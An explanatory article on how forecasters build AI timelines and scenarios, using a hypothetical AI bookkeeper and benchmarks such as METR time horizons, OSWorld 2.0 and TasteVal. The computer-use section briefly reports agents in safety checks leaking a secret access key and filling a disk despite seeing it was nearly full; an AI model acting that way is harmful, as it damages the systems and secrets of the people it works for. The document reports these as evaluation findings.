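# How forecasters build AI scenarios when they do not know when key capabilities will mature

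## Timelines, scenarios and capability milestones

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things and what may happen once they can. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and independent forecasters all do it. Much of it concerns systems that could do most paid intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such systems would need some abilities that present AI has only in part, such as working on a job for months or getting better at it through practice. Nobody knows when those abilities will become dependable, but the people who read the forecasts still have to set budgets, write laws and train staff.

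Forecasters describe the future of AI using timelines and scenarios. A timeline is a forecast of when a specified event will happen, usually given as a range of dates with probabilities. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and it does not need to include a probability.

### Dates and stories

To make a timeline for a capability, a forecaster divides 100% probability among the coming years and "never". Suppose she gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. Her median is 2032, meaning she thinks the capability is as likely to arrive by then as not. Her 80% range runs from 2028 to 2050, and most of it lies after the median, so quoting only 2032 leaves out how much later she thinks the capability could arrive.

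*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites a forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. In January 2023, its members put the median arrival of AGI at about 2043 but gave a 28% chance that it would come by 2030. A planner could reasonably act on either the median date or the chance of earlier arrival.

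A timeline also depends heavily on how forecasters define the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, not from different evidence about AI, since the same survey produced both figures. It also comes from the fact that employers have to adopt the machines before jobs are automated.

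Scenarios can help planners test a policy against different futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five for British officials. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI displaces mainly junior staff. In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029, and it displaces large proportions of office workers by 2030. An official could test a retraining scheme against both and may find that one large enough for the milder scenario would fail in the harsher one. This test doesn't require probabilities, and the Office deliberately gave none, but deciding how much to spend on fixing the scheme depends on how likely each scenario is.

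Scenario planning is older than AI forecasting. Herman Kahn developed it at RAND, and the oil company Shell drew on it for the long-term planning it began in 1965, according to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023). Pierre Wack, who ran much of that work, explained in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that ordinary forecasts are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today. They therefore fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company needs them most. An early set of Shell's scenarios failed because it only quantified obvious uncertainties and left managers with nothing to decide. Later scenarios prepared them for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date. Harvard Business Review (2013) judged that this kind of scenario planning was never really about prediction.

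Daniel Kokotajlo brought timelines and scenarios closer together in August 2021 with an essay, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He observed that most stories, unlike real events, are built backwards from an ending. He expected reality to diverge from his account quickly. Five years later, he reviewed the essay with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He counted his prediction of AI assistants as a success and his prediction of a flood of AI propaganda as largely a miss. As lead author of AI 2027, a detailed narrative of the next few years of AI development, he used much the same procedure.

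Dated probabilities are easier to score than stories, and Kokotajlo concedes to Collier that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. He defends stories on the grounds that writing the steps down changes the author's mind about them. A possibility that sounded absurd may turn out to consist of reasonable moves, or the author may find a hole in the plot that rewriting cannot fix. A story also settles what people mean by phrases such as "fast takeoff", which otherwise lead to misunderstandings.

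Scenarios seem useful as a way of thinking, but the case for believing them is weaker, since a story can be unlikely overall even if each step is plausible. Forecasters therefore use both timelines and scenarios. Timelines constrain the dates in a scenario, and the scenario describes how events on those dates would affect people living at the time.

### Four capabilities and one bookkeeper

A capability is something an AI system can do. It usually first appears in a demonstration that works some of the time, with its makers on hand, and it matures as it becomes dependable without close human help. A milestone is a level of capability defined so that people can check whether an AI has reached it. "AI will be good at accounting" fails as a milestone because no observation would settle whether it had happened. "An AI closes a firm's accounts for twelve consecutive months, and an outside accountant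 finds no material error" is much better, though someone still has to define "material."

If a joinery firm with eight employees had an AI keep its books for a year, the AI would need four capabilities that forecasts of advanced AI often depend on.

The AI needs **computer use**, the ability to operate ordinary software and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It has to fetch statements from the bank's website and enter them in the accounting package, even after the bank redesigns the site.

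It needs **judgement**, the ability to choose well when nobody can quickly check which answer is right. For example, the firm pays a builder £4,000 for work on the workshop roof. The payment is a cost of this year if the work was a repair, but an asset if it was an improvement. The software will accept either entry, and the tax office may query the choice two years later.

**Learning from experience** means gaining and keeping skills during use, after training has ended. For example, a business owner explains in March that one customer always pays two invoices with a single transfer. A competent human bookkeeper needs to be told this only once, but an AI that has forgotten it by April will send the customer a reminder for money already paid.

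**Persistent agency** is the pursuit of a goal over days, weeks or longer, with corrections along the way. For example, an AI that handles quarterly tax returns must prepare each one on time without being prompted. If a mistake made in February surfaces in June, the AI must reopen the earlier months and carry the correction through.

Strength in three of these capabilities will not make up for failure in the fourth. For example, an AI with excellent judgement would still fail to keep the books for a year if it lost track of the job partway through.

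Researchers already test AI on parts of accounting work. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks set in a fictional company frozen at the end of a month, with its records, business history and software. Most failures by the three best models were reasoning errors, such as spotting a discrepancy early and then contradicting that finding in the final entry. However, a frozen month shows little about whether an AI learns the firm's habits or can keep doing the job over time. AccountingBench, described in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, comes closer to testing this because it uses a year of financial data from a real software company and compares AI with a human accountant.

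### How METR constructs a time horizon

Forecasters would like one number to track from year to year across very different AI systems. The most influential candidate is the time horizon, devised by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests advanced AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

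For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. In one of the shortest, the AI picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In one of the longest, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours.

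Next, the researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average as they attempted most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had no successful times, so they used their own estimates.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times. The researchers reduce every attempt to a pass or a fail, and where a task yields a score on a scale they set the pass mark at a human level of performance. That leaves, for each AI, a scatter of success rates against human task lengths, high on the left and low on the right. Through this scatter they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near certainty to near zero:

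p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fitting procedure finds h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. With natural logarithms, σ reaches 0.8 when its argument is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). For example, a hypothetical AI with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and about a 23% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

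People often misread AI time horizons. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its measurements, that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is also an average across tasks: on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

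METR's human completion times also need careful interpretation, because the people it times are new to the task. In one comparison on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The joinery's owner would compare the AI with a bookkeeper who has known the firm for years, which is a much harder standard to meet.

A year of bookkeeping only partly counts as a year-long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up. Entering a thousand unrelated invoices is therefore a short task repeated many times. The long task is the part of the bookkeeping where work in June depends on work done in February.

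Reliability is a further difficulty. An AI with an 80% chance of closing the books correctly each month has about a 7% chance of getting through twelve months without an error, if errors are independent. At 99% a month, the chance is about 89%. This calculation is too pessimistic for a system that catches some of its own mistakes, as human bookkeepers do. Still, dependable use requires success rates well above the ones METR reports. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on.

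Time-horizon measurements also have an upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. Even with that set, METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable. The time horizon is useful evidence about some of the capabilities needed for the joinery's year, but forecasters have to extrapolate to get more from it.

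### From a capable system to a changed society

Suppose the bookkeeping milestone falls in 2029. What has happened by then? Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often run together.

- **Capability existence** is the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. An AI keeps a test firm's books for a year, and perhaps nobody outside the company hears of it.
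- **Operational deployment** begins when the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Accounting packages include the AI, and joineries switch it on.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which the effects become measurable on a significant scale, for instance in the number of bookkeepers in work.

The delays between these stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. Past delays are therefore a poor guide to future ones, but some delay is likely, and it explains much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters. For example, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until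 2045 may both be right.

An AI capability may be deployed before it matures or long afterwards. Firms often adopt a tool before it is dependable and pay someone to watch it, but objections from insurers or tax authorities can delay deployment. The Government Office for Science generally assumes in its scenarios that more capable AI will be used more widely, though it acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this.

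The RAND review also advises on how to use forecasts. It synthesises other people's work, and language models largely drafted it under the researchers' direction, so its advice should be judged on its reasoning. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and warn against picking one date and optimising for it. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and the reviewers rate specific dates among the least robust signals available. A probability alone also gives a decision-maker little help in choosing an action that might change it.

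An accountancy college could follow the advice by taking an early, a middle and a late date from a timeline for the bookkeeping milestone, say 2028, 2032 and 2045, and writing a scenario for each. It would then look for courses worth teaching in all three scenarios and decide in advance which events should lead it to reconsider.

Scenario planners still need probabilities, though. Preparing for the 2028 scenario costs money that the college could spend on its present students, and Sarma and colleagues themselves note that concern about catastrophic outcomes, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precaution. A planner who prepares for every plausible and serious future has no rule for when to stop. The college must eventually decide how much to spend preparing for the early date, and for that it needs a timeline, even a rough one.

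## How four capabilities are defined and measured

Any timeline for the bookkeeping milestone starts from an estimate of how good AI already is at computer use, judgement, learning from experience and persistent agency. Researchers have tested computer use for years and have recently built several tests of judgement, but persistence over weeks is expensive to test, and learning from experience is hard to tell apart from good note-taking. A high score doesn't show that a capability is mature until someone defines how good it must be, and forecasters set that standard in very different ways.

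### Computer use

An AI that operates software as a person does must read the screen, find the right button or field, act on it and check what happened, often hundreds of times in one job. The best-known test of this, OSWorld, gives the AI a written instruction and a real desktop with ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. A script then inspects the state of the computer and records a pass or a fail. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

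AI now scores higher than people on this test. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a corrected version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top entry at 90.2%.

These tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs, and little of a bookkeeper's work fits into two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, therefore presents a harder test with 108 tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In a task close to bookkeeping, the AI submits an expense claim. It has to follow a guide to an old claims portal, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, match it against emails and bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email that changes the claim can arrive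 while the AI is working. The records also contain an inconsistency that the AI can resolve only by asking the user, played by another AI model.

According to Epoch AI, the test produces two scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which the AI passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. In XLANG Lab's own runs, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finishing 20.6% of the tasks in full and getting a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. An employer would send back an expense claim with the right amounts but the wrong account code, even though it would earn most of the partial credit.

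OpenAI reports higher scores for newer models, with 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes a task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 5 as 70.2%. These are probably partial scores, because 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol would be an ordinary improvement on GPT-5.5's partial score but five times GPT-5.5's rate of full completion. A forecaster who compared 72.6% with the earlier 20.6% could therefore see a huge jump that came mostly from a change of measure.

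In XLANG Lab's runs, agents dropped constraints stated in the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Few failures came from clicking in the wrong place or writing bad code. This suggests that agents' skill at operating a screen is fairly mature, and that what limits them on longer jobs is closer to judgement and persistence.

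OSWorld 2.0 still leaves out some of what the joinery's AI would face. Live websites change their layouts and block automated visitors, so XLANG Lab built its own stable copies of email, banking and other services. This makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't test whether an agent can cope when a bank redesigns its site. The agents could also do some of the work without using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, which works well only when a program allows it.

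An agent can also score well while causing damage. In one of XLANG Lab's safety checks, an agent uploaded a software project and leaked a secret access key with it. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. An AI bookkeeper could likewise produce tidy accounts after sending the customer list to the wrong address.

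### Judgement

Judgement is hard to test because it matters most when nobody can quickly check the answer, and a test needs an answer to score against. Researchers get around this by letting an AI act on its choices and measuring the outcome, by waiting to see whether its forecasts come true, or by comparing its choices with experts' choices.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures outcomes in AI research. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test supplies the problem, so it covers only experiments and interpretation.

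It consists of eight tasks. To keep them out of future training data, Jaffe and Sherburn published only an example task that they did not use. The example gives the researcher about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from which they must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text, with all nine languages counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how much poor-quality text to accept in a language with little else.

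Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate taste from programming skill. The AI under test describes each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The AI under test then designs the next experiment. This repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, or until 120 hours have passed.

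The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI writing their code. They had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the human baseline, so it is much harder to beat than the average expert's attempt.

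The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert used ÷ computing the AI used, to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count the whole time budget for the side with the lower score, and only the hours the other side took to reach that score. For example, if an expert finishes 40 hours with a score that the AI passed after 20, the multiplier is 2, meaning the same AI research would take half as long on the same hardware. Counting the whole budget exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the weaker side may have stopped improving well before its hours ran out.

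Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its result covers seven. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123, mostly salary.

The rate of improvement depends heavily on which measure a forecaster uses. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores of AI and experts, ignoring how quickly each reached them. By that measure, AI's performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Recent models seem to reach good results much sooner, while the results themselves improve at the old pace.

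The AI researchers also had weaknesses. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. According to an AI classifier's labels for 540 of the AI submissions, the better ones mostly combined published techniques, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. The human submissions didn't either, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip leaves little room for invention.

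TasteVal's tasks return a clear score, usually within ten minutes. This is an important limitation because the judgement that matters for forecasts is choosing well without such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to get closer to this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is harsh on the AI because the experts had worked with the score visible. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that the AI relies a good deal on being scored.

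*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme, removes feedback altogether. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research and discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores. The AI then had to predict which proposal they preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, while random guessing would agree on 50% and another human researcher on an estimated 77%. The test includes the choice of problem, which TasteVal leaves out. However, it scores the AI against the experts' opinions, so an AI would lose marks if it was right and the experts were wrong.

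Forecasting ability can be measured more reliably, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points.

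Professionals do better against bots when compared as individuals than as teams. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The teams may be level because combining forecasts cancels out individual errors, which could help the bots more. But combining only helps if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

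The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate test, although its human forecasts date from 2024. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions have been exceptionally accurate.

AI has therefore caught up with strong human performers on questions that a fairly prompt result can settle, but it still trails them on questions that only experienced opinion can settle. The joinery's roof falls somewhere in between, because the tax office may query the builder's £4,000 two years later or never look at it. An AI trained on thousands of settled repair disputes could do well on this kind of question, but it would learn little from the joinery's own accounts, since most of its choices there would never be graded.

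### Learning from experience

Developers have several ways to ensure that an AI retains information, but only some of them count as learning. For example, the AI may need to use in April what the joinery's owner told it in March about the customer who pays two invoices at once.

The simplest form of memory is a long context. A language model's context is the text it works from, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The AI can use a conversation from March in April if it is still in the context. But the context has a maximum length, a longer one takes more computation to process, and the information in it is lost when someone starts a new conversation.

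Stored notes last longer. The AI writes "this customer pays two invoices at once" in a file, and software puts the file back into the context when the customer's name comes up. This would probably solve the transfer problem. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an experienced bookkeeper's sense that something about a receipt is odd. The AI must also recognise in March that the fact is worth writing down, and later find the note among hundreds of others.

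Developers also retrain their models, releasing a new version every few months. Each version learns from newer data, which may include records of how people used the last one. This can make the AI better at bookkeeping in general, but the training data is unlikely to include the joinery's customer, and the owner may not want the firm's accounts in it at all.

The closest equivalent to human learning is a lasting change to the model during use. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In principle, these could keep changing as the AI works, so that it became better at the joinery's books as an employee does. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that the developer would have tested the model for safety before it changed, and each customer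 would end up with a different model.

Lasting changes made to the model during use clearly count as learning from experience. Periodic retraining doesn't, because it happens outside use. Notes are a borderline case, and whether they will prove good enough is part of the dispute over how abruptly this capability will arrive. The wording of a milestone can settle in advance whether notes count. An AI could use notes to reach the milestone "The AI applies in April what the owner told it in March", but "After a year, the AI has improved as much as a new bookkeeper would" probably requires more.

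The tests of computer use and judgement show only how well AI learns within a single job. In Jaffe and Sherburn's runs, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of their 40 hours of computing, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. The newer model made better use of the results of its earlier experiments within a run. But every run started afresh, so a model could not use what it had discovered in previous attempts. OSWorld 2.0 also starts each task from its own prepared desktop, so an agent cannot draw on what it learned in earlier tasks.

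Researchers could test whether an AI keeps its skills by measuring it four times. They would record how well it does a job at first, give it several weeks of practice with corrections, and test it again on new cases of the same kind. They would repeat the test after the AI had spent a month on unrelated work, to see what had lasted. A final test of its older skills would show whether the new ones had displaced anything. Running the experiment both with and without access to notes would show whether any improvement came from the model itself or from its notes. Such an experiment takes months, and the developer has usually released a newer model by the time it finishes.

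Forecasters consider this weakness serious enough to treat continual learning separately. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists continual learning among the areas where AI lags behind people. In the paper's "Progress Continues" scenario, AI in 2030 can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, but it is still poor at continual learning. A variant of that scenario is called "Forgetful AI". Such an AI might close the joinery's books every month and still need to be told again about the customer's transfers.

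### Persistent agency

Tests of persistent agency need to be long, which makes them expensive. Researchers either simulate the passage of time or run an agent on a demanding job for hours or days.

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, simulates months of running a vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, each of which is easy. Some models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it broke down. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then start doing irrelevant things and rarely recover. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's context filled up, so a larger context alone would not have prevented them.

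Those models are now old, but XLANG Lab found a milder form of the same problem in 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models it compared completed more than 10% of tasks that take about two and a half hours, and none completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Partial scores remained fairly high on the long tasks, so the agents did much of the work but failed to finish it correctly.

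Part of this decline occurs because a longer task contains more chances to go wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passes 83.5% of the old two-minute OSWorld tasks. If a 1.6-hour task were just 48 of them in a row, with independent errors, the model would finish fewer than one in 5,000. It finished about one in five, so agents evidently avoid or recover from many of the errors that would cause failure under this calculation.

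XLANG Lab sorted the agents' activity into categories and found that detecting and repairing errors took up less than 7% of it in every model. The agents were weakest where a task depended on information that nobody had stated or that changed during the work, and keeping a joinery's books involves a lot of both.

Agents do much better on long jobs when something keeps checking their work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's runs, which could last up to five days, the best models kept making progress late in their budgets, but they received a score for each experiment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an even more impressive example, in which the AI formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out in a language that a computer can check. The checker rejects any invalid step, so an agent can't carry an error forward for long.

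The Fermat proof is also a single demonstration. It shows that an AI can sustain a very difficult project for 30 hours, but not how often the AI would fail, which the joinery's owner needs to know. Even the longest of these runs lasted far less than a year. Simulated months pass quickly and omit much of what makes a real year difficult, such as a change in the tax rules or an owner who takes three weeks to answer a question.

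### Where to set the bar for maturity

In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored above the human baseline on the original OSWorld but was well below human researchers at judging proposals. It was also tested on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, where human judges count a project as a success only if a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Later that year, Hong (2026) used a similar standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She tried six models on tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI, and none did the work as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

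Some of the spread in these test results comes from differences in the tasks, and the rest comes from differences in the standard for success. Passing a scripted check is easier than satisfying a client, and satisfying a client once is easier than being worth employing. Forecasters must choose a standard to estimate when a capability will mature, and the main scenario projects have chosen three different ones.

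The OECD rates AI on nine abilities on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is close to full human ability. Three are seeing, handling objects and controlling robots. The other six are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (with metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking), and knowledge (with learning and memory). In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on each. Hobbs and colleagues use the scale to describe each of their scenarios for 2030, so a scenario can show AI that is, for example, excellent with language but poor at handling objects.

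The scale is less useful for estimating when the four capabilities will mature. Judgement falls mostly under metacognition and critical thinking, which includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Computer use draws on vision, language and problem solving but has no indicator of its own, and neither does persistent agency. Knowledge, learning and memory share a single score, although AI knows far more than any person and is poor at learning on the job. Because the scale has only five levels, AI can improve for years without changing its score, then appear to leap when it crosses a boundary. The published scores are also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

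The British government's scenarios instead compare AI with people, based on whether it outperforms most humans or human experts at a kind of work. This comparison is easier to understand and test, but "expert" covers a wide range. TasteVal's baseline was the best of at least two experts on each task, and Opus 5.5 would have beaten the average expert by more. In Wilson's contest, the bots matched the professionals as a team, but the best professionals still beat every individual bot. Either result could fairly be used to judge whether AI has reached expert level at forecasting.

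Comparing an AI with most people would also set a very low bar for some of these jobs. Most people can't keep a company's books, so an AI could do it better than they can and still be of no use to the joinery.

Kokotajlo and three colleagues set their bars differently in the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress that they published in December 2025. Two of their milestones rest on what an AI company would prefer to give up:

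- An **Automated Coder (AC)** is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** arrives, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Another of their milestones, **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Like the British one, this is a direct comparison with people, but the standard is much higher.

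The preference tests compare what AI can do alone with what people can do alone, so a company can reach the milestone while its people still contribute. Suppose a company's AI could produce 60 units of useful code without its engineers, the engineers could produce 50 without AI, and together they produce 100. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 40 units.

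These tests have the advantage of covering the whole job. A benchmark includes only the tasks its designers thought of, whereas a company that imagined losing its engineers would have to consider everything they do, including work nobody has written down. The tests also account for speed and price. An AI that made more mistakes than an engineer could still pass if it was fast and cheap enough for the company to find and fix its mistakes.

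The disadvantage of defining a milestone by a company's preference is that no company will dismiss its engineers to test it. Outsiders would have to rely on what managers say they believe, and managers have reasons to exaggerate the AI's abilities when raising money and to play them down when talking to regulators. The preference can also change while the AI stays the same, for instance because engineers' salaries rise. Forecasters can predict such milestones, but they may find it hard to agree on whether one has been reached.

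The joinery's bookkeeping shows how much the forecast date can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose everyone agrees that AI will keep a small firm's books for a full year without a material error 30% of the time in 2028, 50% in 2029, 70% in 2030, 82% in 2031 and 91% in 2032. Suppose also that owners who do their own books manage a year without a material error 45% of the time, and professional bookkeepers 90%. The bookkeeper charges £12,000 a year and the AI costs £1,000.

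For the preference test, the owner adds the annual fee to the expected cost of errors. If a bad year costs £30,000 to put right, the bookkeeper costs £12,000 plus a tenth of £30,000, or £15,000. The AI is cheaper if it has a clean year more than 53% of the time. If a bad year costs £100,000, that threshold rises to 79%.

| Bar for a mature AI bookkeeper | Clean years required | First year it passes |
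|---|---|---|
| It succeeds for at least one firm | A single case | 2028 or earlier |
| It does better than owners who keep their own books | More than 45% | 2029 |
| The owner prefers it to the bookkeeper, and a bad year costs £30,000 | More than 53% | 2030 |
| The owner prefers it to the bookkeeper, and a bad year costs £100,000 | More than 79% | 2031 |
| It matches a professional bookkeeper | At least 90% | 2032 |

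The dates in the example range from 2028 to 2032, though nobody in it disagrees about the technology. The OECD's scale would not give a date without a further assumption, because no particular number of clean years corresponds to a 4 in critical thinking. An AI with good notes might even match the professional bookkeeper without its score for learning rising.

The preference bar also depends on how much the firm could lose, so a joinery and a hospital could adopt the same AI years apart and both be right. The accountancy college from earlier would do best to forecast the share of clean years for each future year. It could then find the date when the AI would meet the bar of whichever employers its students hope to work for.

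## Projecting a capability from its past trend

The simplest way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to assume that it will keep improving as it has so far. A forecaster measures how good AI is now and how fast that measure has been growing, then chooses the level that would count as reaching the milestone. She must also decide whether growth will stay at the same pace. That decision can change the estimated date by a decade and is hard to settle from past data.

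### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR's time horizons suit this method because they have doubled at roughly regular intervals. In an annex to their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues list METR's 2025 estimates for seven kinds of work.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 |
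| Competition mathematics | 119 | 2.9 |
| Driving | 93 | 20 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 |

Computer use was far behind software engineering but improving faster. Its figure is low partly because the tasks in OSWorld, the test used to measure it, are short. Computer use is the only one of the four capabilities the joinery's bookkeeper needs that has its own row in the table. To project the other three (judgement, learning from experience and persistent agency), a forecaster has to find another measure or assume that they will improve as fast as software engineering.

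The software figure is for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Hobbs and colleagues give it as 137 minutes in their table but 217 minutes in their text. METR reported about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the 217 is probably a misreading of "2h17". In January 2026, METR tested GPT-5 on its larger set of tasks and raised the figure to 214 minutes, with a margin of error from 117 to 480. The new estimate is close to 217 by coincidence.

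The doubling time also depends on the period chosen. In the same update, METR estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The OECD's seven-month figure is the longest of these, rounded up.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest figures, published in November 2026. They come from a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the old set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

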